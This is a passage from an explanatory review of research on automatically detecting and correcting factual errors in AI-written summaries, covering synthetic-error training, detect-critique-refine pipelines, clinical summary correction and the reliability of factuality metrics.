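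Neither kind matched the errors summarizers made. On XSum, 60% of BART's errors were unsupported details, which a swap within the source can't produce. On CNN/DailyMail, most errors arose when a summarizer shortened or merged sentences. For example, one summary described two boys from Delaware as in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in the hospital after a trip there.

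Like the corrector, detectors trained on these synthetic errors did much worse on real summaries. Their accuracy was above 90% on new synthetic errors of the same kind, but between 64% and 77% on real CNN/DailyMail summaries and between 51% and 54% on XSum, where guessing would give 50%. A detector trained on 2,000 human-labeled XSum summaries reached 79% on XSum. However, no detector trained on those labels got above 56% on CNN/DailyMail, so even training on real errors from one dataset transfers poorly to another.

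### More data and more specialized data

Zhu, Hinthorn and colleagues trained a similar corrector, FC, around the same time as Cao and colleagues, but on about ten times as many examples (*Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization*, 2020). They made 3.0 million examples from CNN/DailyMail by swapping entities and by back-translation, which varies a text's wording by translating it into another language and back.

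FC made small edits. It changed 48.3% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries by BottomUp, a summarizer from 2018, and 94.4% of the changed summaries contained at most three new tokens. It corrected three wrong names in the draft about Israel's Memorial Day but kept a garbled clause saying that a terror plot "has not been done". According to the article, the French authorities had foiled the plot.

The FactCC score for BottomUp's summaries rose from 83.9 to 85.3. For UniLM, a stronger summarizer, it fell from 87.2 to 87.0. FactCC was trained on similar swaps, so it was better suited to detecting the errors that FC could fix than those FC couldn't. Crowd workers rated FC more favorably, finding its version more factual than BottomUp's draft in 42.3% of judgments and less factual in 15.0%. For UniLM, the figures were 31.2% and 20.4%. However, the workers saw only summaries that FC had changed, so these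 figures don't measure the errors it missed.

Another option is to copy the errors that models make when summarizing one kind of text. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Capturing Speaker Incorrectness*, first examined 100 summaries of SAMSum chats written by a small BART model. Only 47% were correct, and nearly half of the faulty ones confused the speakers. In one chat, Molly has a free ticket to a concert by the band Muse. Hannah turns it down because she doesn't like them, and Anna accepts it. According to the model's summary, neither Hannah nor Anna likes the band.

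To make such errors, a program adds a speaker to a reference summary, removes one or replaces one with another, then adjusts the verb if necessary. Half of the training examples stay unchanged. The corrector, a larger BART model, first predicts whether the draft needs an insertion, a deletion, a replacement or no change. It then adds a code for that prediction to its input and writes the corrected summary. During training, some versions also learned to list the speakers in the reference summary.

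On synthetic errors, the version with this exercise predicted the right kind of repair with an F1 of 94 out of 100, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. On real drafts by the small BART model, it changed 9.5% of the summaries, and human judges preferred its version in 61% of these cases and the draft in 19%. It therefore improved about 6% of all drafts. The initial sample suggests that roughly a quarter of drafts contained speaker errors, so the specialized corrector probably still missed most of the errors it was built to fix.

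### Letting a language model choose the falsehoods

Rules can only produce errors that someone thought of. *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization* (Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a language model to propose errors. Its corrector, FactEdit, learns from errors generated in four steps.

1. A program splits the first five sentences of each news article into subjects, relations and objects. "Ana paid a 400 deposit", for instance, has the subject "Ana", the relation "paid" and the object "a 400 deposit".
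2. A BART model learns to fill in one of these phrases when it is missing, using the rest of the article as context. This is the infilling model.
3. The program blanks out phrases in reference summaries in the same way, and the infilling model ranks possible replacements by probability.
4. Candidates ranked 5 to 15 go into the blanks, which turns the reference summaries into faulty ones.

The infilling model never trains on reference summaries, so it can't memorize their phrases. Balachandran and colleagues expected its top candidates to be true and lower-ranked ones to be fluent and plausible but false. For "Ana ____ a 400 deposit", the top candidate might be "paid" and a lower one "got back". This method can therefore introduce errors in verbs, which Cao and colleagues' rules did not change.

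A lower-ranked candidate may also be true. If the candidate were "put down", for example, the corrector would learn to change wording that was already right. Balachandran and colleagues checked 500 examples by hand and found that over 90% of the replacements were false. If that rate holds for all 1.23 million damaged examples from CNN/DailyMail, up to about 120,000 of them may train the corrector to make unnecessary changes. The team left another 20% of the training data unchanged so that FactEdit would be trained on summaries that need no correction.

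FactEdit, also a BART model, corrects one sentence at a time. Its input has three parts:

P(correct sentence | faulty sentence, whole summary, relevant passages)

The whole summary is included to help with errors that depend on other sentences, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person. A program finds the relevant passages by picking the three source sentences that overlap most with the faulty sentence, along with the two sentences before and after each.

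Balachandran and colleagues tested whether this context helps by removing parts of it. On CNN/DailyMail, the DAE score fell from 75.36 to 74.23 when they removed the whole summary, but only to 75.03 when they also removed passage selection. On XSum, removing the whole summary lowered FactCC from 23.91 to 22.89. This drop is odd because XSum summaries are one sentence long, so the whole summary only repeats the sentence FactEdit is correcting. If removing a duplicate can shift a score by about a point, these small differences are weak evidence that the context helps.

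### FactEdit's large gains and small ones

The abstract of the FactEdit paper reports average gains of about 11 points on CNN/DailyMail and 31 points on XSum in DAE score, the percentage of summaries that DAE classifies as consistent. These gains were measured on FRANK, a collection of summaries by several mostly older systems. On the full test sets, with drafts by BART, the scores hardly changed. In the table, FactEdit corrected only the summaries that FactCC had flagged as faulty.

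| Drafts | Summarizer | DAE before | DAE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, FRANK | Seq2Seq | 29.71 | 54.29 |
| | BottomUp | 70.28 | 80.00 |
| | BART | 72.57 | 81.71 |
| | BertSum | 82.29 | 82.86 |
| | Pointer-generator | 93.14 | 90.86 |
| XSum, FRANK | BertS2S | 5.71 | 40.00 |
| | TConvS2S | 4.00 | 29.14 |
| | TranS2S | 2.86 | 36.00 |
| | Pointer-generator | 0.57 | 32.00 |
| CNN/DailyMail, full test set | BART | 74.85 | 75.36 |
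| XSum, full test set | BART | 20.03 | 20.13 |

The average gain on the CNN/DailyMail part of FRANK is 8.3 points across all five systems. Leaving out the pointer-generator, a summarizer that copies heavily from the article and whose score fell, raises the average to 11 points. The samples were also small. The FRANK percentages move in steps of 0.57, which implies about 175 summaries per system, so BertSum's gain amounts to a single summary.

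On XSum, all four FRANK systems started below 6%, so they had much room to improve. But BART also had room to improve on the full XSum test set, where it started at only 20%, and it gained just 0.1 points, or about 11 of some 11,000 summaries. The age of the summarizers can't be the whole explanation either, because BART's CNN/DailyMail summaries gained nine points on FRANK but only half a point on the full test set. Balachandran and colleagues don't explain the difference.

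They also retrained Cao and colleagues' corrector for comparison. On BART's XSum summaries, it lowered FactCC from 21.93 to 7.01 but left DAE unchanged at 20.03, so only FactCC suggests that it did harm. FactEdit raised FactCC to 23.91. Two annotators then rated 20 XSum summaries corrected by each system and gave FactEdit 3.33 out of 5 for factuality, against 3.10 for the older corrector. They did not rate the uncorrected drafts, so the ratings show only a small advantage over that corrector.

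FactEdit's infilling method of creating errors did not carry over well to dialogue. Gao and colleagues trained correctors on errors made by infilling and by swapping rules, then scored them out of 100 for how closely their edits matched human corrections of real SAMSum drafts. The swapping rules scored higher than infilling with T5 as the base model (8.89 to 1.57) and with PEGASUS (9.48 to 3.33). Infilling scored higher only with BART (5.23 to 4.15). Further training on 1,200 human-checked summaries raised the scores of all three rule-based correctors, but none scored above 16.

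### When the reference summaries are wrong too

All of these methods assume that the reference summary is correct, but Goyal and Durrett cite an estimate that about 75% of XSum's reference summaries contain errors or unsupported information. Correctors trained on these summaries can learn to add unsupported details, just as summarizers do.

In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022) faced the same problem with hospital records. They used a section of each patient's discharge summary as the reference and the earlier notes as the source. Only about 60% of the medical terms in the references appeared in the notes, and 59% of the roughly one million reference sentences lacked full support. They trained a model on examples made from the other 41%, then used it to revise the sentences without full support.

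Their system has two parts. Strictly, ReDRESS is the name of the first, a BART model that makes the errors. During training, a program deletes part of a sentence and swaps some of its medical terms for related ones, and the model learns to restore the original. A code in the input gives the number of swaps to undo. To produce errors, Adams and colleagues withhold the original terms and set the code one too high. The model then fills the sentence with plausible terms that don't belong there.

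The second part, the reviser, learns from good and bad revisions by maximizing

Σ log *p*(good revision) + Σ log(1 − *p*(bad revision))

A good revision turns a damaged or unrelated sentence into one that the notes support. A bad revision either produces another damaged version or leaves an unsupported sentence unchanged. The second sum works like the unlikelihood penalty that Huang and colleagues later used to train summarizers. It gives the reviser examples of what not to write, which Cao and colleagues' training lacked.

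Some sentences need a small edit and others need almost complete replacement. Without guidance, the reviser changed too much in sentences that needed small edits and too little in those that needed replacing. Adams and colleagues therefore added codes that specify how much of the new sentence should come from the old one and how much from the notes. They have the reviser write ten versions of each sentence with different settings, then use a separate score to pick the best.

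In one reference sentence, a patient was coughing and received two kinds of Robitussin, a cough medicine. The notes mention the cough but not the medicine. The reviser kept the cough, removed the Robitussin and added that the patient was on BiPAP, a form of breathing support that the notes mention twice. The revised sentence is consistent with the notes, but adding BiPAP goes beyond a minimal correction.

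To find out which parts of the method mattered, Adams and colleagues trained summarizers on the revised references and used a medical language model to check whether each summary sentence followed from the notes. With the full method, 76.3% of sentences did. The figure fell to 72.1% without the errors made by ReDRESS, 72.4% without bad revisions, and 62.5% without the codes that control the amount of rewriting. Controlling the amount of rewriting therefore mattered more than any one source of training errors.

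The reviser can also correct finished summaries. Among sentences that copied equally heavily from the notes, Adams and colleagues found that the medical model classified corrected sentences as supported more often than drafts. The gain was largest when the same model was also used to choose among the candidate corrections, so part of the gain comes from the selection method.

### Errors written by large language models

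Large language models can now write errors of almost any kind on request. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, gave GPT-4o correct texts from many tasks, including summarization, along with definitions of 11 error types and three examples of each. GPT-4o wrote faulty versions and then checked them, and 82.3% passed. The researchers then trained a model with 14 billion parameters on about 90,000 examples, a third of them correct and the rest faulty. The model names the type of error, marks the faulty words and corrects them in a single answer.

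On a test set of correct texts and texts with injected errors, the model distinguished the two 89.10% of the time, compared with 63.08% for GPT-4o. On FaithBench, a collection of real summaries by language models, its balanced accuracy, which gives faulty and correct summaries equal weight, was only 51.85%. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o scored 56.29%, so FaithBench is hard for other detectors too. Xu and colleagues measured the quality of the corrections only on injected errors.

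More varied synthetic errors have not closed the gap between performance on synthetic and real errors, and newer models have the same problem. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tested how well models could locate errors in long image captions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an F1 of 0.64 on injected errors and 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4 had 0.45 and 0.07. An injected error is a local change to an otherwise clean text, whereas a real one tends to be connected to the text around it. The models ranked in much the same order on both kinds, so synthetic errors can still help compare systems even when scores on them overstate how well each system works.

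Models also detect errors that people make less well than synthetic ones. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026), the best word-level F1 on synthetic errors was 52%. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in that test, reached only 16.9% on 147 errors taken from published corrections. Neither of these 2026 studies concerns summaries, and both measure detection rather than correction. But Cao and colleagues' corrector also failed most often at detection.

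The errors that training data should imitate have changed. In *HALoGEN* (2025), 83% of the errors in summaries by stronger models came from misreading the source, and 17% introduced outside facts. Earlier, unsupported details made up 60% of BART's errors on XSum. The two figures come from different datasets, so the texts may explain part of the shift. If the shift holds more widely, data for training models to correct today's summarizers should contain more misread relations and fewer invented details.

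One way to reduce the mismatch is to add practice on errors that no program injected. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CECOR*, did this for factual claims about Wikipedia topics. Their method, CECoR, breaks a correct claim into reasoning steps, damages one step and reassembles the claim. This can produce errors that involve several connected facts. After training on such pairs, the model moves on to claims that existing datasets label as false, for which it has no corrected versions to copy. It learns from a reward instead:

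reward = agreement with the evidence + similarity to the original claim + fluency

On claims with human corrections, this second stage raised the share of outputs that GPT-4o mini judged correct from 0.49 to 0.94 for a three-billion-parameter model. However, GPT-4o mini had also supplied the reward during training. The score for keeping the words that the human correction kept fell from 84 to 72, so the model also rewrote more of each claim.

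On a harder set of claims with injected errors, the trained model scored 0.80 with both DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two judges not used in its training. GPT-4o mini, which was given only written instructions and not trained on corrections, scored 0.80 and 0.85 with the same judges.

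## How do large language models correct summaries?

A large language model can correct a summary without having trained on faulty ones, because a prompt can describe the task. Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, tested the simplest version, which they call direct refinement. The model receives the source and the draft, with instructions to edit anything the source doesn't support, make as few changes as possible, and copy the draft if it has no errors.

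GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, left 66% of the summaries in one test set and 87% of those in another unchanged. A separate detector flagged errors in about three quarters of the second set, so even if many of those were false alarms, GPT-4 probably left a lot of errors in place. The model has to decide whether there is an error, find it and repair it, all in response to the same prompt. If it wrongly decides that a summary has no error, it doesn't attempt the other two steps.

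Direct refinement can also make a summary worse. In *MAMM-Refine*, Wan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it with the newer GPT-4o and scored the summaries with MiniCheck, a detector that estimates how well a source supports each sentence. The average score rose from 74.4 to 77.6 for summaries of media interviews. It fell from 82.1 to 76.9 for summaries of meetings and from 77.6 to 75.8 for summaries written by a chatbot. But when GPT-4o rated the same summaries for factual consistency, the average didn't fall on any of the three sets, so the evidence of harm comes from one metric.

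### Detect, Critique, Refine

Wadhwa and colleagues divide the work among three models. Their method, Detect, Critique, Refine (DCR), works as follows.

1. A program splits the draft into sentences, and a detector, MiniCheck, compares each one with the source. If every sentence passes, the draft stays as it is.
2. For each sentence that fails, a language model called the critic quotes the wrong phrase, explains why the source doesn't support it and suggests a fix.
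3. Another language model, the refiner, receives the source, the whole draft and all the feedback. It makes the suggested repairs with as few changes as possible.

With *x* for the source, *y′* for the draft and *sᵢ* for its sentences, the feedback *F* and the corrected summary *y″* are

*F* = all critic(*x*, *y′*, *sᵢ*) for which detector(*x*, *y′*, *sᵢ*) = error

*y″* = refiner(*x*, *y′*, *F*)

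The critic's prompt already identifies the sentence as wrong, so the critic doesn't have to check whether it is. The refiner applies all the feedback in one pass so that the edits fit together.

On the draft about Ana and Ben, MiniCheck should flag all three sentences, since each contains an error. A good critic would then write something like this:

| Sentence | Wrong phrase | Reason | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
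| 1 | "will" | The landlord only might allow the dog. | "might" |
| 2 | "500" | Ana paid 400. | "400" |
| 2 | "relaxed" | Ana says she is still nervous. | "nervous" |
| 3 | "from Leeds" | Nobody mentions where the boxes are. | delete |
| 3 | "although" | Ben chose Friday because the van is free. | "because" |

This feedback gives the refiner enough information to make the minimal correction. Unlike the correctors that replace or delete entities, a critic can describe any kind of error.

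A mistake at one step carries over to the next. If MiniCheck labels the first sentence as supported, though one small word in it is wrong, the sentence never reaches the critic and the summary still has the landlord promising to allow the dog. If the critic's feedback covers "500" but not "relaxed", the refiner has no instruction to change Ana's mood.

Vectara's commercial corrector returns a minimally changed summary and an explanation of what it changed and why, according to the company's documentation page *Hallucination correction*.

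### Does a separate detector help?

Wadhwa and colleagues built three versions of DCR, all with MiniCheck as the detector. One used GPT-4 as both critic and refiner. The other two used small open models from Meta, Llama 2 (seven billion parameters) and Llama 3 (eight billion). Wadhwa and colleagues trained the Llama models on feedback and corrections that GPT-4 had written for faulty summaries.

They tested the systems on two sets of summaries. The first contained 267 summaries of media interviews, each about 50 words long. These came from TofuEval, a collection of dialogue summaries in which people have labeled each sentence as supported or not. The second contained 272 summaries of about 230 words each, which Llama 2 wrote in response to requests from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

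DCR was compared with direct refinement and with two methods that each leave out one of its steps. In "feedback, then refine", the critic reviews every sentence and can report that there is no error. In "detect, then refine", MiniCheck identifies the faulty summaries, but the refiner gets no feedback about them.

The table uses these measures:

- AlignScore is an automatic score from 0 to 1 for how well the source supports the summary. The table gives the change after correction.
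- The rating is GPT-4's judgment of factual consistency from 1 to 5, given separately to the draft and the corrected summary. Again, the table gives the change.
- "Better" and "worse" are the percentages of summaries for which GPT-4 scored the corrected version higher or lower than the draft when it saw both together. The rest were ties.
- MiniCheck is the change, in percentage points, in the share of summaries in which MiniCheck finds no error. Wadhwa and colleagues report it only for methods that use MiniCheck.

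In each cell, the first number is for TofuEval and the second for UltraChat.

| Model | Method | AlignScore | Rating | Better (%) | Worse (%) | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Direct | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.03 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | |
| | Feedback, then refine | −0.01 / 0.00 | −0.04 / 0.02 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | |
| | Detect, then refine | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.22 / 0.01 | 7 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 8.2 / 5.9 |
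| | DCR | 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.15 / −0.10 | 13 / 7 | 4 / 9 | 19.1 / 21.3 |
| Llama 3 | Direct | 0.05 / 0.02 | 0.20 / 0.08 | 11 / 6 | 1 / 0 | |
| | Feedback, then refine | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.02 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | |
| | Detect, then refine | 0.05 / 0.00 | 0.19 / 0.08 | 9 / 3 | 1 / 0 | 7.5 / 4.4 |
| | DCR | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.33 / 0.04 | 17 / 14 | 1 / 4 | 22.1 / 23.9 |
| GPT-4 | Direct | 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.22 / 0.08 | 13 / 6 | 0 / 0 | |
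| | Feedback, then refine | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.49 / 0.28 | 25 / 21 | 1 / 4 | |
| | Detect, then refine | 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.27 | 19 / 19 | 0 / 0 | 17.2 / 5.5 |
| | DCR | 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.53 / 0.21 | 21 / 18 | 2 / 2 | 19.9 / 22.8 |

DCR clearly helped the small models on TofuEval. With Llama 3, it improved 17% of the summaries and made 1% worse. On UltraChat the results were mixed, and with Llama 2 DCR worsened slightly more summaries than it improved.

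The small models did poorly without a detector largely because they had learned to copy sentences unchanged. For "feedback, then refine", the training data included equal numbers of correct and faulty sentences, and the critics learned to answer "no error" almost every time, including for 99% of the TofuEval sentences in which people had found an error. The critics for DCR were trained only on faulty sentences, and they named the same error as the human annotators in 58% of cases. Cao and colleagues' corrector had probably also learned to copy from its training data. The detector therefore helped by deciding which sentences needed correction, which the small models had not learned to do well, and different training might have narrowed the gap between the results with and without it.

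GPT-4 did about as well without the detector, MiniCheck. "Feedback, then refine", which skips the detector, improved slightly more summaries than DCR on both test sets. GPT-4 named the same error as the annotators in 76% of cases when it reviewed every sentence itself, but in 61% of cases in DCR, because MiniCheck had already passed many of the faulty sentences as correct. However, GPT-4 over-corrected without the detector, changing 92% of the TofuEval summaries, more than half of which were already correct.

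The MiniCheck column is the weakest evidence in the table. MiniCheck was used both to select sentences for correction and to score the results, so edits that raised its score count as improvements even if they introduced other errors. On UltraChat, DCR with Llama 2 raised the MiniCheck score by 21 points, while the average rating from GPT-4 fell.

The content of the feedback also mattered. When Wadhwa and colleagues trained the Llama 3 critic only to point out the wrong phrase, GPT-4's rating of the corrected TofuEval summaries rose by 0.19. It rose by 0.39 when they trained the critic to give a reason and suggest a fix as well. General-purpose critics did worse. One of these, SelFee, was trained to comment on the overall quality of a text. With SelFee's larger version as critic and an untrained Llama 3 as refiner, 12% of the TofuEval summaries improved and 31% got worse. Wadhwa and colleagues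 noticed that feedback from such critics was often about missing details, even when they were prompted to check factual consistency.

### Errors that never reach the critic

On TofuEval, MiniCheck flagged 64% of the sentences in which people had found an error, and GPT-4 then correctly identified the error in 61% of all the faulty sentences. In 50 corrections that Wadhwa and colleagues checked by hand, GPT-4 as refiner carried out 92% of the feedback on average. Multiplying the last two figures suggests that about 56% of the errors would be correctly identified and acted on. More than three quarters of the remaining 44% were errors that MiniCheck had not flagged.

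Wan and colleagues separated the two steps more directly by giving GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet human labels showing which sentences were wrong. In 95% to 99% of cases, the models then named the same error that the annotators had described. With labels predicted by the models, the figure was 67% to 70%. Nearly all of the difference came from faulty sentences that the detector had marked as correct.

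MiniCheck also flags many correct sentences. On TofuEval, annotators found errors in only 54% of the sentences it flagged. A critic told to explain an error in a correct sentence may invent one. GPT-4 recommended no change in 20% of the feedback that Wadhwa and colleagues examined by hand, but the trained Llama critics did so in only 2% to 4%, probably because their training data contained no correct sentences.

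Large language models are not reliable detectors either. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, asked four models to describe every error in a summary in their own words. The test used 1,405 news summaries from DeFacto, including 284 without errors. The researchers had rechecked the labels and found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that the original annotators had considered correct. GPT-4o matched each model's list to the annotated errors, and a human check showed that the matching was accurate.

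Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the four models, ahead of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. It found 67% of the errors, and 66% of the errors it reported were real, for an F1 of 0.67. The best prompt gave an average F1 of 0.60 across the four models.

The average share of errors found dropped from 57% to 42% when the models were first asked whether a summary contained any error and were asked to list errors only if they said yes. The models were less likely to call a summary faulty than to list individual problems, which may also be why GPT-4 returned so many drafts unchanged under direct refinement. When the researchers replaced the models' yes-or-no answers with the correct ones, Claude's F1 rose only to 0.71, so much of the difficulty lies in finding every error in a summary already known to be faulty.

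The models most often missed details that were true but absent from the source. In one example, an article mentions that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary correctly adds that the asteroid is Ryugu. A model that already knows the name may accept it even though the article doesn't give it. To test this explanation, the researchers replaced such details with similar false ones. The models then caught the error in 88.1% of cases, although they had missed the true versions.

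In many false alarms, the models flagged a summary for leaving out information, even though the prompt limited the check to what the summary included. For example, a model might flag the corrected sentence about Ana because it omits that she is *still* nervous. A corrector that acted on this flag would add words to a sentence that was already correct.

### Newer detectors

Detection has improved since these tests. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained a detector with eight billion parameters that explains its verdicts. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large Chinese model, first wrote verdicts and explanations for existing examples. The team discarded those with a wrong verdict or an unhelpful explanation and trained a Llama model on the rest. In a second stage, the model earned a reward for each of three things:

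reward = correct verdict + useful explanation + correct format

An explanation counted as useful if an untrained copy of the Llama model gave the right verdict after reading it.

The table shows macro-F1 scores on the two parts of TofuEval. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for supported sentences and the F1 for unsupported ones.

| Detector | Interviews | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 76.9 |
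| MiniCheck | 74.3 | 77.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning | 65.5 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 83.5 | 91.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.4 | 79.8 |
| FaithLens | 85.1 | 87.2 |

FaithLens and GPT-5.2 scored about 11 points higher than MiniCheck on interviews. Reasoning before answering raised DeepSeek's score by 18 points on interviews and 8.5 on meetings. Checking 1,200 examples cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

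If detection limits DCR, replacing MiniCheck with one of these detectors should lead to more repairs. Si and colleagues did not connect FaithLens to a corrector, so the size of the improvement is unknown. FaithLens's explanations could also serve as feedback, though Wan and colleagues found that their detectors' explanations matched the human description of the error in 52% to 57% of cases, about 12 points below the best separate critic.

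### Combining several models

Wan and colleagues tried to improve each step of DCR by having several models work on it together. For detection, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet first judged each sentence independently. Each then read the other's answer and could change its own, for up to ten rounds. Balanced accuracy on the meeting summaries was 76.5% for GPT-4o, 77.7% for Claude and 80.2% for the pair. Two copies of the same model did no better than one, probably because they tended to make the same mistakes.

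For the other two steps, critiquing and correcting, choosing among finished answers generally worked better than having the models rewrite their answers after reading each other's. The final system, MAMM-Refine, uses GPT-4o and Claude together to detect errors. Two copies of Claude then write critiques and choose the best one, and two copies of GPT-4o write corrected summaries and choose the best one.

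| Method | Interviews | Meetings | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 74.4 | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o, direct refinement | 77.6 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o for all three steps | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.5 |
| MAMM-Refine without detection | 81.7 | 86.7 | 80.8 |
| MAMM-Refine | 82.4 | 87.4 | 81.5 |

Most of the gain in average MiniCheck score came from splitting the task into steps. Using several models added another 3.2 points on interviews, but only 0.8 on meetings and 1.0 on UltraChat, and required many more calls to large models. The detection step added just 0.7 points on each set, which agrees with Wadhwa and colleagues' finding that a strong critic gains little from a separate detector.

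*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) presents MECV, a system that splits a summary into claims and has two models, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat, check them against the article and web sources. Each model scores a claim from 0 (fully supported) to 1 (fully contradicted). If the average exceeds 0.5, a third model, Qwen-Plus, rewrites the claim with minimal changes. The process can repeat up to three times.

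When two models' scores are averaged, one model can prevent a correction. For example, if one model gives a claim a score of 0.9 and the other gives it 0, the average is 0.45 and the claim stays in the summary.

Xie and Ni tested MECV on 100 news summaries, 57 of which contained an error inserted by changing a few words. It left all 43 correct summaries unchanged but also left most of the errors in place. A separate model scored how strongly each summary contradicted a correct version, on a scale from 0 to 100, and MECV lowered the average score of the faulty summaries only from 72 to 69. When Llama 3.3 replaced Qwen-Plus, MECV made no edits.

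Three human evaluators nevertheless rated MECV's summaries 4.08 out of 5 for factual reliability, compared with 3.72 for the drafts, on a sample of 50. This difference is hard to reconcile with how few summaries MECV edited.

### Checking the feedback before using it

A corrector can also be trained to check an unreliable detector's feedback before using it. Yun, Oh and colleagues (2025) did this in *ReFeed* with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. To create the training data, they gave a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, a source, a draft, feedback on the draft and the best available summary of the same source. QwQ wrote out its reasoning as it checked the feedback, rejected what seemed wrong and revised the draft. The team kept 7,700 examples in which the revision was better than the draft and trained the small model to imitate both the reasoning and the revision.

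ReFeed gives the model feedback on missing and unnecessary information as well as factual errors, so the model also adds and removes correct content instead of making only minimal corrections.

Yun and colleagues compared feedback from a weak detector, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one, built on a Llama model with 70 billion. GPT-4o judged the revised summaries. The drafts scored 78.0 for factual consistency.

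| Corrector | Weak detector | Strong detector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted with the same feedback | 80.1 | 83.3 |
| ReFeed | 82.7 | 84.6 |

The better detector raised the prompted model's score by 3.2 points and ReFeed's by 1.9. Learning to question the feedback made ReFeed less dependent on the detector, but it still did better with good feedback. DCR scored 81.2 with the same small Llama model and weak detector.

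### Correcting clinical summaries in rounds

DCR corrects each summary once. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) run the detector again after each correction. Their draft summaries explain a hospital stay to the patient in plain language, and the source is the medical team's account of the stay.

The detector marks suspicious phrases in the draft. The model that wrote the summary then keeps each marked phrase if the source supports it, and otherwise corrects or removes it. These steps repeat on the new version until the detector finds no more errors or the process reaches a fixed limit. The prompt also includes an instruction to add missing important facts, so this method, too, goes beyond minimal correction.

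The team tried two detectors. One, MedCat, links medical terms in the summary and the source to standard vocabularies and flags summary terms that have no counterpart in the source. The other, based on annotation guidelines called MedAlign, is a language model that marks errors according to written instructions.

The corrections can also train the summarizer. Each draft and its corrected version form a pair, and a technique called direct preference optimization teaches the model to prefer the corrected one. With *x*, *y′* and *y″* as before, the training loss in its standard form is

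L = −log σ(β [log (*p*(*y″* | *x*) / *p*₀(*y″* | *x*)) − log (*p*(*y′* | *x*) / *p*₀(*y′* | *x*))])

Here *p* is the probability the model being trained assigns to a summary, *p*₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it, and β controls how far the trained model may move from the original. The loss falls when the corrected summary becomes more likely relative to the draft. After training, the model writes its summaries in one pass, without a detector or extra delay.

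Clinicians counted the errors without knowing which system had written each summary. Two of them checked every summary from Llama 3.1 8B, and the team resolved their disagreements.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Unsupported details | Contradictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Corrected without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Corrected with MedCat | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Corrected with MedAlign | 17 | 5 | 22 |
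| Trained on clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Trained on drafts and corrections | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Without a detector, the model removed most of the contradictions but introduced more unsupported details than it removed. The instruction to add missing facts may have encouraged this. With MedAlign, the total number of errors fell by 24%, from 29 to 22, although a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

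Training on the pairs cut Llama 3.1 8B's errors by almost half, to 15. Errors fell from 26 to 13 for Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, but only from 15 to 13 for Google's Gemma 3 with four billion. A single clinician counted the errors for these two models. GPT-5, which was only prompted to write the summary, made 36 errors on the same task, more than Llama 3.1 8B made before the training.

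Training on the clinicians' own summaries nearly doubled the number of errors. Clinicians can use information that is missing from the account the model receives, so a model trained on their summaries, like one trained on XSum's reference summaries, learns to add unsupported facts.

Unlike Huang and colleagues' experiment, this one included both training and correction at the time of use. Training left 15 errors, while correction left 22. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the training pairs came from MedCat and the best corrections came from MedAlign. Training reduced unsupported details from 21 to 7, but the number of contradictions stayed at 8.

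## How can one tell whether a correction worked?

The clinicians in the hospital study counted errors by hand, which is slow and requires expert readers. Most studies of correctors instead use a factuality metric, an automatic score of how well the source supports a summary. They score the summaries before and after correction, and if the average rises, they conclude that the corrector works.

Gao and colleagues objected that a higher average score doesn't show which errors the corrector repaired, and that the corrector can also raise the score by replacing the summary with a completely new one. To find out how reliable the metrics are and to build a better test, they collected draft summaries that people had corrected by hand.

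### 4,000 summaries checked by hand

They took 500 dialogues each from SAMSum and DialogSum and collected a summary of every dialogue from four summarizers (BART, UniLM, MV-BART and CODS). Seven college students did the annotation, each after a trial round of 40 summaries that the researchers reviewed. For each summary, an annotator decided whether it was factually correct. If it wasn't, the annotator marked the wrong words, named the type of error and wrote a corrected version under three rules:

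1. Change as little as possible.
2. Substitute words where you can, and delete only where substitution is difficult.
3. Keep the result as grammatical, coherent and free of repetition as possible.

This kind of repair is called a reference correction. It is much closer to the draft, as measured by BLEU, than the dataset's reference summary is.

### Four metrics and 1,666 corrections

The annotators found errors in 793 SAMSum drafts and 873 DialogSum drafts. A reliable metric should score the human correction of each draft higher than the draft itself. Gao and colleagues tested FactCC, DAE, QuestEval and BARTScore this way. QuestEval is a question-answering score, and BARTScore measures the probability that a BART model assigns to the summary, given the source. The table shows how often each metric's score rose, stayed the same or fell after a person corrected the draft.

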